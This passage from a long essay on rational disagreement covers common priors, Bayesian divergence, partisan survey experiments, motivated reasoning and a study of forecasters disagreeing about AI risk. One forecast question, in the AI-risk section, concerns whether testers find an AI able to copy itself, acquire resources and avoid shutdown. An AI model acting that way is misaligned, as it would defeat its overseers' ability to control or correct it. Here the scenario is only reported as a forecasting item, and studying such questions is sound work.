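In the top row, an open universe has 35 of the 50 points, which is the 70% probability Nora gives it. In the bottom row it has 15 of 50, the 30% she would have given it after the swap. The columns show that she had a 70% chance of receiving the prior that favours an open universe if the universe is open, but only a 30% chance if it is closed. So she must think she was more likely to receive the accurate prior than the inaccurate one. By the same reasoning, Omar must think this about himself. They therefore disagree about the origins of their priors as well as about the universe.

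Now suppose Nora thinks a swap was equally likely whatever the universe is like. She would then learn nothing about the universe from finding out who got which prior, so her pre-prior would give an open universe the same probability in both rows. But pre-rationality requires 70% in one row and 30% in the other. She can satisfy it only if the two priors are the same. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. The proof uses only the consistency of one person's beliefs, so it doesn't assume that their pre-priors match.

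The usual accounts of human differences treat people symmetrically in this way. If there were a gene for optimism, a woman would be no more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was justified, and her genes would be no better a guide to the truth than her sister's. Hanson thinks the same holds for attitudes that children copy from adults. Some children may be better at extracting information from what they hear, but that would be a difference in information, not in priors. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post twelve years later, he wrote that someone with an unusual prior has to believe "my prior had special origins".

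### Whether failing the requirement is irrational

Wei Dai, who wrote two essays about Hanson's paper, tested the pre-rationality requirement on an artificial case. A programmer tosses a coin to decide which of two priors to give an AI about a different coin that someone will toss later. The optimistic prior gives heads a 60% chance, and the pessimistic prior gives it 40%. If the AI receives the optimistic prior and learns all this, it can be pre-rational only by believing that the two tosses are correlated, which it knows is false.

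The AI breaks no law of probability, and its own beliefs give it no reason to change its estimate. Suppose it wants its estimates to have a small squared error. Because it believes heads has a 60% chance, it expects an average squared error of 0.24 if it keeps its estimate and 0.25 if it moves to 50%. If the coin is fair, keeping the estimate gives 0.26, so moving would have been better, but the AI can't tell that from its own beliefs.

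Abram Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI's position, but finds his diagnosis hard to apply. Real agents have no pre-prior. It is a set of beliefs that Hanson adds from outside, and Demski asks why an agent should care about a conflict with beliefs it doesn't hold. Hanson also lets people take account of what they have learned about their origins, such as the laws of genetics, but doesn't explain how that knowledge should change their opinions.

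Demski gives an example in which the right response is clearer. Cosmic rays occasionally strike a robot's memory and alter its beliefs. Its designers can build it to distrust a memory cell when it finds evidence that a ray hit the cell, and to repair itself unless the damage is too great. A person who inherited her optimism is worse off, because she has no earlier, undamaged opinion to restore.

Wei Dai had made a similar complaint in *reflections on prerationality*, and suggested how the AI could solve the problem. The optimistic and pessimistic versions are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 50%, the other would have done the same, which is true of no other number. Hanson answered the general complaint by saying that nobody should expect a complete recipe for becoming rational, and that he had tried to add one constraint to a growing list. Demski agreed that demanding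 a recipe at the outset would be unfair, but thought that a lasting failure to find one would count against the constraint.

Another worry is that the argument would also apply to values, since people inherit them as haphazardly as their beliefs. Wei Dai asked whether pre-rational people would need to have the same values too. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person who has them. His reply is also an answer to Morris's question about why probabilities should be less personal than utilities. The distinction is plausible for a question like whether a part will crack, even if the line between beliefs and values is sometimes blurred.

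A case from the discussion of Wei Dai's example shows that the requirement is too strong as it stands. A lottery decides who gets a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that correctly gives any lottery ticket a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. If superstitious Sally had won, she would have built it to give her own tickets a one-in-ten chance. Riana's AI thinks Sally's version would have been wrong. Its beliefs are sensible, but Hanson accepted that it is not pre-rational as he defined the term, because it doesn't treat the prior it would have received from Sally as informative.

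Failing pre-rationality therefore doesn't make an agent irrational. Riana's AI can point to a difference between the two builders that a bystander would recognize, while the AI with the coin-toss prior has no such difference between itself and its mirror image. It is reasonable to ask people to stop relying on their priors when they can find nothing in the origins of those priors that favours one over the other. If Clara and Dan discover that only chance made her gloomy and him cheerful, both should move towards what they would think if they didn't know which temperament they had. If Dan is cheerful because he has watched similar parts survive for twenty years, his cheerfulness rests on evidence and isn't really a prior, so he should share that evidence with Clara.

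### How the same evidence can drive people apart

With the cracked samples, Clara and Dan agreed about what each result meant. People who disagree about what a result means can change their beliefs in opposite directions when they learn it. Dorst cites a 2014 paper in which Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two Bayesians can do this when, for example, they disagree about how reliable a source is.

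Suppose Clara thinks there is a 75% chance that a part is faulty, and Dan thinks 25%. A laboratory will inspect it. Clara believes that the laboratory rejects 75% of faulty parts and 25% of sound ones. Dan suspects that the laboratory works for a competitor who wants them to scrap good parts and use bad ones, so he believes it rejects 25% of faulty parts and 75% of sound ones.

| | Before the report | If the laboratory condemns the part | If the laboratory passes it |
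|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Dan | 25% | 10% | 50% |

If the laboratory condemns the part, the gap grows from 50 points to 80. If it passes the part, they agree. Before the laboratory reports, neither can expect to become more confident on average, because if one result would raise their confidence, the other would lower it. So they can't use the report to explain a change in confidence they could have foreseen.

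Some evidence suggests that people treat sources this way. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants raised their belief in a claim when a reliable source made it and lowered it when an unreliable source did. They also rated sources as more reliable for making claims they expected. This can entrench a disagreement, since Clara and Dan will each come to trust the sources that agree with them. A source may be more persuasive when it speaks against its own side. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* reports two studies in which people responded to political sources this way.

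Savage argued that a Bayesian who hasn't ruled out the truth will eventually learn it from informative evidence, so two such people should end up agreeing even if they started with different priors. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that this depends on knowing how the evidence relates to the truth. For example, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites may reasonably conclude that a country has a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere they look, they will start to doubt their instruments.

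In a version of their main example, Clara and Dan watch an endless series of results from one test. Clara starts out thinking there is a 1/3 chance that a design is flawed, and Dan thinks 2/3. Clara is almost sure the test is right 70% of the time, and Dan is almost sure it is right 75% of the time. Each allows a tiny chance that the test is uninformative. Suppose 70% of the results indicate a flaw. Clara expected this rate from a flawed design, so she becomes nearly certain that there is a flaw. Dan expected 75% if the design was flawed and 25% if it wasn't. After enough results, he can't attribute the difference to luck, so he concludes that the test is uninformative and stays at 2/3. Whatever the long-run rate is, they finish about 1/3 apart or more. Each could have foreseen this, because each was almost sure that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

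Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any standard model of learning, some arbitrarily small doubt about the evidence has an effect like this. The effect depends on how quickly people's probabilities fall off for unexpected rates, and doubts that follow a bell curve leave agreement intact. They also show that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's opinions come close together for a long time before separating. Clara and Dan would need several hundred results to tell a 70% rate from a 75% rate with any confidence. So this mechanism explains long disputes over large bodies of data better than a dispute over a few tests. An observer can often settle it by trying the test on designs whose flaws everyone already knows.

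Psychologists have looked for this kind of divergence since a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. *Knowledge through social networks* describes how each participant read one article purporting to show that capital punishment deters crime and another purporting to show that it doesn't. People in such experiments tend to find the article that supports their own view more convincing. But most people may not become more extreme in their views. In *Contested science*, only 11.9% of participants did so after seeing evidence on climate change, and 8.76% after evidence on nanotechnology.

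### Dorst's case for predictable change

All of these models keep the martingale property, so a rational person can't expect her own opinion to drift in a known direction. Dorst observes that people's opinions do drift predictably. When he left for a liberal university and an old friend stayed in a conservative town, both could have guessed which of them would come to favour gun control. A permissive view of evidence doesn't make this drift rational. If Dorst could foresee that his standards would change, and his opinion with them, then by the standards he held at the time he should have expected to become less accurate.

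Dorst gives up a different assumption, which he calls No Ambiguity. Under this assumption, a person with rational opinions is always certain which opinions are rational. He thinks people often have good reason to be unsure. For example, someone looking for a word that fits P?A?ET knows what to think once she has found "planet". If she finds nothing, she can't be sure whether there is no word or she has missed an obvious one.

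Dorst turns this into a model in which Haley wonders whether a fair coin landed heads. She gets a few seconds to look at a string of letters that can be completed into a word if the coin landed heads and can't otherwise. When there is a word, she finds it half the time. Dorst supposes that a completable string also looks slightly more like a word, and that Haley can respond to this difference without being sure she has noticed it.

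| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian's confidence in heads | Haley's confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 58% |

Haley is never further from the truth than the standard Bayesian, and sometimes she is closer. But her confidence rises by 8 points on average, and she can know this beforehand. It rises because the search helps her more when there is a word than when there isn't.

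Dorst tested whether real people drift like this. Half the participants saw a completable string when a coin landed heads, and the other half saw one when it landed tails. The first group's average confidence in heads ended up at 57.7%, and the second group's at 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, and their opinions diverged significantly less. The result supports Dorst's claim that ambiguity makes opinions diverge, but an experiment can't show that the divergence was rational.

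A standard Bayesian would object that if Haley can respond to how word-like a string is, she should be able to account for that response and remove the drift. Dorst replies that this assumes she can always tell what she has noticed. Whether to accept his model depends largely on whether that reply is convincing.

Dorst's stronger conclusion is that people can confidently predict that they will become partisans. An average rise of 8 points falls far short of this, so he needs another concession. He has Haley do many searches and asks her whether more than half of the coins landed heads. She starts at 50% and can foresee that she will become almost certain that they did. This would be impossible if each step had to improve her expected accuracy on every question. Dorst requires improvement only on the questions she should care about, and lets her forget the letters after each search. Each step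 then still looks worthwhile to her when she takes it, although beforehand she would have expected the whole series to mislead her. Dorst acknowledges that some readers will want to keep the stricter standard and reject this part of his argument.

Dorst thinks political disagreement works similarly. People look hardest for flaws in studies that oppose their views, and are better at finding them there. If they find a real flaw, they can discount the study, but if they don't, they remain unsure whether it has one, so their opinions move further in the direction they already favoured. Each choice of what to examine may still be the one most likely to improve their accuracy at that moment.

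This weakens the inference from predictable disagreement to bias in only some disputes. It applies best to broad claims that rest on many ambiguous pieces of evidence, most of which people have forgotten or have no time to discuss. Dorst expects people to roughly agree about individual facts once they talk them through. If Clara and Dan are arguing about one part and have all the test results in front of them, his account gives Dan little excuse for always ending up below her.

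Dorst's argument gives an observer a reason not to blame Haley for drifting, but it doesn't make her reliable. Her average confidence in heads is 58%, but only half the coins land heads, and after many searches she will be almost certain of a claim that is true about half the time. An observer deciding how much to rely on Haley should discount her opinion just as they would a biased person's.

### How to recognise a difference in priors

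Different priors can explain only some disagreements. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* makes this point in response to the complaint that "anything can happen" once theorists stop assuming a common prior. An observer can therefore look for the particular patterns that different priors would produce.

If Clara and Dan differ only in their starting points, new evidence should move their odds in the same direction and leave the ratio between them unchanged. In the stress tests, Dan's odds were always one-ninth of Clara's. If his odds fell to one-fiftieth of hers after a crack that both accept as evidence of a flaw, his starting point would not explain the change. The observer should get their estimates before the tests begin, since Dan may later misremember his starting point as one that makes his conclusion look reasonable.

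If Clara and Dan move in opposite directions, they may disagree about the source. The observer can ask each of them where their opinion of it came from. Dan may have seen the laboratory's invoices to the competitor, which would give him information that Clara lacks. If he can say only that he has never liked the laboratory, he is relying on a prior, and Clara can ask whether he would expect a stranger to share it.

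She can check for the asymmetry Dorst describes by having each of them look for flaws in the evidence for their own side. The experiments he cites suggest that telling people to be unbiased does little, but getting them to examine both sides equally hard reduces the effect. If the gap narrows, uneven scrutiny was part of the cause.

The observer can also ask the parties to write down how they will respond to the next result before they see it. Dan should be willing to write that he will fall to 10% if the laboratory condemns the part and rise to 50% if it passes the part. If he is, his distrust of the laboratory is a real difference in priors, and it can count against him as well as for him. If the laboratory passes the part and Dan then says its reports mean nothing after all, the observer needs an explanation other than different priors.

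## Telling insincere answers from biased beliefs in people

If different priors can't explain why Dan dismisses the laboratory's report, he may not believe what he says, or he may believe it because he wants it to be true. An observer who hears only his estimates can't tell which, because both would skew them in the same direction.

Several experiments have tried to distinguish insincere answers from biased beliefs. Many study American voters, because Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions. In a 2010 poll, for example, 45% of Republicans but only 8% of Democrats said Barack Obama was born abroad.

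### Paying people for correct answers

People who answer surveys usually lose nothing by giving a false answer. A Republican who privately thinks that Obama was born in Hawaii can say otherwise just to support his side. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues call this *cheerleading* in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), and they tried to discourage it by paying people for correct answers.

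The researchers first worked out whose answers a payment for being right should change. Suppose a Democrat is asked whether unemployment fell under a Republican president, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that it did. Being right is worth 1 to her, and cheering for her party is worth *c*. Saying that unemployment fell is then worth 0.7 to her, and denying it is worth 0.3 + *c*, so she denies it if *c* is above 0.4. If a payment doubles the value of being right, the two answers are worth 1.4 and 0.6 + *c*, and she denies it only if *c* is above 0.8. The payment therefore changes her answer if *c* is between 0.4 and 0.8.

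If she thinks the chances are even, however, she gives the party answer whenever *c* is above zero, no matter how large the payment is, because she expects to earn the same whichever answer she gives. To change her answer, the researchers would have to pay her for saying "don't know".

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked 419 Democrats and Republicans ten politically charged questions in an internet survey. A random half of the sample earned another entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer. The researchers estimated that a correct answer was worth only about 17 cents. They scored every answer from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, the average gap between the parties was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%.

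In 2012, a second experiment tested 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants answered by moving a slider along a scale. Some received a flat fee, and some received between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. Others were paid for correct answers and could also earn a fraction of that amount by choosing "don't know".

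| What participants were paid for | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 14.5% | |
| Correct answers | 5.8% | 60% |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 2.8% | 80% |

On the question of how much unemployment had changed under George W. Bush, these gaps amount to about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

When "don't know" earned money, it made up 48% of the answers. Even people paid only a fifth as much for it as for a correct answer chose it 46% of the time. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so guessing at random would have earned them about as much on average. They apparently thought they could do little better than chance. In the journal version, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognize this.

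The 80% figure needs care because the researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale, regardless of party. If both parties chose it equally often, this scoring alone would cut a gap of 5.8% to about 3.0%, close to the 2.8% they found. So the people who still gave an answer seem to have disagreed about as much as those paid only for correct answers. Paying for "don't know" as well showed how many people were guessing, but there is little sign that it reduced disagreement among the others.

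Paying people for correct answers may also change their answers without making them more sincere. Money may make people think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were careless rather than insincere. And someone who distrusts official statistics may still give the official figure if she expects the researchers to mark it correct. Bullock and colleagues regard their first estimate of cheerleading as a lower bound because the payments were small, but either possibility would make that estimate too high.

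### Sincere partisans and partisan guesses

*The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a later experiment by the political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar in which payment had much less effect. They asked 2,700 people whether statements such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election" were true, and how sure they were. Before answering, each participant chose one of five news articles on the topic to read. They paid a randomly chosen group for correct answers.

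The payments only slightly reduced the divide between the parties. Participants with money at stake were just as likely as others to choose articles from partisan sources. Peterson and Iyengar also tracked the web browsing of 855 consenting participants and found that the slant of what they read at home matched their choices in the study. Peterson concluded that people were largely expressing sincere disagreements, although the divide might shrink more on topics where being wrong has more serious consequences.

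The two teams asked about different facts. Peterson and Iyengar deliberately chose ones that politicians and the press were fighting over at the time, so participants had probably heard their own side's version often. They also let participants read an article first, so someone with no idea how many illegal votes there were could pick a source she trusted and form a belief from it. Participants in the earlier experiments had 20 seconds and nothing to consult. Either difference could explain why payment had less effect, but neither team tested this.

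Question format matters too. In *A Measurement Gap*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) suspected that commercial polls encourage guessing. They cite an analysis in which fewer than 9% of media polls offered a "don't know" option. In 2017 they randomly assigned 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk to one of four versions of the same nine questions, on topics such as Obama's birthplace and global warming.

The first version imitated commercial polls. It had no "don't know" option, gave some background, and often mentioned that some people believed the false answer. Participants who saw it were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party than when it didn't. Leaving out what other people believed made no real difference, with a gap of 38 points. Also adding a "don't know" option and asking people not to guess reduced the gap to 21 points. Removing the background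 as well left it at 22. Counting only correct answers that people were confident about shrank the gaps by about another half.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the polls exaggerate partisan gaps mainly because people who don't know the answer guess in their party's favour. In 2015, Gaurav Sood, with Markus Prior and Kabir Khanna, had instead attributed the exaggeration to people who knew the right answer and deliberately gave the wrong one.

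A Republican who thinks that Democrats run the economy badly, but has no idea what happened to unemployment under Joe Biden, will say that unemployment rose if a pollster makes him choose. He isn't lying, since he does think this more likely, and a Bayesian with his opinion of Democrats would give the same answer. A Republican who has seen the figures and says the same thing is lying, but a poll without a "don't know" option records the two answers identically.

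An observer can avoid this confusion by letting Clara and Dan say "I don't know" without losing face, and by asking how confident they are. If everyone will soon learn the answer, she can also offer to pay them for accuracy. An estimate that moves 30 points when she offers payment was probably not a considered belief. If Dan's estimate doesn't change, he probably means it, but he may still be biased.

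### Why a partisan reaction to news may not be bias

People shown news that suits them and news that doesn't usually trust the first kind more. This comparison is the obvious test for bias, but it can't distinguish bias from Bayesian reasoning, which would produce the same result.

Suppose a Republican thinks there is an 80% chance that the murder rate rose under Obama, and a Democrat thinks there is a 20% chance. A stranger tells them that it rose. Both know that the stranger is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies. The stranger is therefore a truth-teller if the rate rose and a liar if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the Republican should now be 80% sure that the stranger tells the truth, and the Democrat only 20% sure. They disagree about the stranger's honesty even though neither engaged in wishful thinking.

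The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that much of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning is weak because it doesn't separate party loyalty from prior beliefs. Researchers usually vary whether a piece of news suits a participant's party. But news that suits her party also tends to fit what she already believes, so her reaction may come from those beliefs rather than from loyalty. The 1979 experiment on capital punishment, in which people found the study that supported their own view more convincing, has the same weakness.

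It is also hard to measure people's priors and calculate how much the evidence should change them. People generally change their minds too little, whichever way the evidence points, and this can hide a small bias. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) lists eight earlier studies that compared how people respond to good and bad news. Three found that people learn more from good news, and five found no evidence that they do.

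### Messages that should change nobody's mind

Thaler's solution was to send people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. In one question, participants saw the US murder rate for 2008, 54 per million people, and had to estimate the rate for 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. They gave their median, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. The computer then told each of them either that the answer was higher than this number or that it was lower. The message came from "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News. They could earn more by being accurate at both stages.

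Each message says whether the answer is greater or less than the participant's own median guess, so she should think it equally likely to be true or false. A Republican who guessed 70 and a Democrat who guessed 40 have very different priors, but each gives "the answer is greater than your guess" a 50% chance. If they start out thinking that the two sources are equally likely, they should still think so after reading the message. The same holds for people who cling to their priors or underreact to all evidence, because the message gives them no evidence about its source. Anyone who consistently trusts "greater" more than "less" must therefore have a reason other than their prior or a general tendency to underreact.

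Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. They answered questions on nine political topics and, on average, rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment with new participants a year later confirmed the results.

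Thaler models motivated reasoning by treating a wish as an additional piece of evidence. To produce a gap of 9 points, a welcome message would have to multiply the odds that the source is truthful by about 1.2, and an unwelcome one would have to divide them by about the same amount. This effect is weak compared with that of each cracked sample in Clara and Dan's stress tests, which multiplied their odds by 4. The 9-point gap is also much smaller than the 60 points by which two unbiased people differed over the stranger. So motivated reasoning is real, but a large partisan gap in trust may come mostly from priors.

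Small biases can do harm if they are always in the same direction. Participants guessed the answers to questions, then rated how likely messages about those answers were to be true. If a guess was too high, a true message said the answer was lower and a false message said it was higher. On the political topics, participants' guesses had tended to err in the direction they favoured, so the false message was often the more welcome one. They rated the false messages 6 points more likely to be true than the true ones.

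Participants might have been cheering here too, by marking messages as true because they liked them. Thaler checked this by asking half of them for a second guess after they had seen the message. Someone who only wanted to support her party would already have slanted her first guess and have no reason to move further. But people were more likely to revise their guess to follow a message that suited their party than one that didn't, which suggests that they believed it. The check isn't conclusive, because a message might give someone an excuse to slant her guess further than she had dared to at first.

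People may also have made a hasty first guess, then thought again and moved towards what they had really believed all along. Their first number would then not have been their median, and trusting one message more could be reasonable. Thaler found no sign that people thought harder about one kind of message. They spent an average of 14.6 seconds on welcome messages and 14.8 seconds on unwelcome ones. This doesn't fully exclude the possibility, since people could spend equally long on both and still end up closer to their party.

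An average over 897 people doesn't show that any one of them is biased. But an observer could adapt the design to test Dan. She asks him to estimate how many hours a part will last, choosing a number he thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then hands him a note that says "longer" or "shorter", and tells him that a coin toss decided whether the note is true. If, over fifty parts, he judges "longer" notes to be true much more often than "shorter" ones, he probably wants the parts to last. His experience with similar parts can't explain the difference, because his estimates should already reflect it.

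### Bargainers with the same case file

Thaler had to use people's political party to infer what they wanted. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues instead gave people a stake by randomly assigning them to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Each pair read the same file, drawn from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver after a collision. Each participant privately predicted what the judge would award, with a small bonus for an accurate prediction. The two then tried to negotiate a settlement, and delay cost both of them money.

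Participants randomly assigned to be plaintiffs predicted larger awards than those assigned to be defendants. Everyone had read the same case file, and the assignment was random, so the two groups should have had the same prior beliefs on average. Participants are unlikely to have given insincere answers to support their side, because the other side never saw the predictions and accurate ones earned a bonus. The remaining explanation is that they read the file in a way that favoured their own case.

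A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. When participants learned their roles only after reading the file, the gap between their predictions was less than half as large, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. If people had simply been reporting what they hoped for, the timing should have made little difference. Much of the bias seems to have entered while they were reading, when they could still decide which facts to take seriously.

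Courts and managers can use this finding. A judge can have a court-appointed expert read the file and write down an opinion before the expert learns which side it helps. If two engineers already have a preferred supplier, a manager can give the test results, with the suppliers' names removed, to a third engineer.

### Two camps that tried to agree about AI risk

In all these experiments, people had a party or a client to favour. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, wanted to know what happens when people who disagree try hard to be accurate. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement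 on AI Risk*.

The eleven sceptics were mostly *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote out their reasons, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

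| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Persuasion did not account for all of the small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

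The Institute chose people because they strongly disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary disagreements persist after 50 hours of work. Scholars with rival theories have reported more success in *adversarial collaborations*, where they agree on a joint study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said that it was complicated.

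Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding kept the two camps from agreeing. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, says in an interview that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Still, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument well without taking it seriously.

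The camps' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years either. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

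The sceptics may still have been open to evidence. By the martingale property, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. Asking what each camp would think if a particular event happened is more revealing.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it doesn't | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if it doesn't |
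|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |

If the camps differed only in their starting points, each event would multiply both camps' odds by the same factor. The first event would multiply the sceptics' odds by about 10 and the concerned participants' by about 1.1. The second would greatly reassure the concerned participants and leave the sceptics' odds unchanged. These figures are medians, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "if it doesn't" columns from people's other answers, so the factors are rough. But they suggest that the camps disagreed about what evidence means as well as about how likely a catastrophe was initially. They also suggest that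 each camp would pay particular attention to people like themselves.

Rosenberg and colleagues think two differences mattered most, one of which was about the longer term. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants saw a 40% chance. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

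The two groups also differed in their general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and they started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

None of this rules out bias, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as a possible cause. Paying people for accuracy can't test for it here, because nobody will know the answer until 2100, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to be paid. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Another commenter suggested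 checking whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, they have a generally different way of thinking, which may or may not be a mistake. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The same check should be applied to the sceptics' distrust of theory.

Another way to judge the camps is to check whose short-term forecasts come true. Most of the questions from 2023 won't be settled until 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored part of an earlier tournament, from which it had recruited the sceptics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022 on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

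Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

This counts against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, at least for AI. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve but right about whether it will kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting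 tournament* reports that people who did well on these questions were about as worried about the long-term risks as people who did badly.

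## Telling a hidden goal from a difference of opinion

The two camps of forecasters were arguing about probabilities, but people at work more often argue about a fact because someone is about to act on it and they care what that person does. If Clara wants a part replaced regardless of what the tests show, she may be arguing with Dan about the tests to get it replaced.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about what to do

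The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In one of his examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a mother doesn't want her son to play football because it is dangerous. He agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so more evidence about injuries is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

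Clara and Dan could be in the same position. Suppose both think a part has a 10% chance of failing within a year. Replacing it would cost each of their departments $1,000. A failure would cost Clara's department $20,000 and Dan's $5,000. Clara therefore expects to lose $2,000 if they leave the part in place, so she wants to replace it. Dan expects to lose only $500, so he wants to leave it. They will oppose each other whenever they agree on a probability between 5% and 20%. The agreement theorem doesn't help here, because they already agree about the facts.

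Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, make the same point about politics. A manufacturer and a consumer may want different trade policies even if both are perfect Bayesians. Taylor and Bosworth also argue that such people should agree on policy if neither gives extra weight to their own interests and values in public debate. But that is a demand for fairness, so rejecting it is not a mistake about the facts.

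Most disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In another of Stevenson's examples, a union wants higher wages and a company doesn't, and they also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen. Stevenson observed that they could settle every factual question and still be in dispute. They could also end the dispute without settling all the facts, if they came to want the same thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on disagreement notes that one can restate any disagreement about what to do as a disagreement about whether a claim such as "we should replace the part" is true. An observer should instead separate what people believe from what they want. She can ask Clara and Dan how likely the part is to fail, and then how likely a failure would have to be before they would replace it. Suppose Clara says 15% and Dan says 8%, but Clara would replace the part at anything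 above 5%. She would then want to replace it even if Dan were right. If she still argues hard for 15%, the most likely reason is that the manager, who will decide, replaces parts only when the chance of failure is above 10%. That gives her a motive to exaggerate, though she may still believe what she says.

### How a conflict of interest limits what people can tell each other

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose goals differ slightly from the listener's. They modeled *cheap talk*, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker, whether true or false.

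In this adaptation of the standard version, Clara inspects a machine and learns exactly how worn it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager considers every value equally likely until she reports. He then sets a maintenance budget on the same scale, and he wants it to equal the wear. Clara's team does the maintenance, so she wants the budget to be 0.1 higher than the wear, and he knows it. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one they want, so if the wear is *t* and the budget is *y*, his loss is (*y* − *t*)² and hers is (*y* − *t* − 0.1)².

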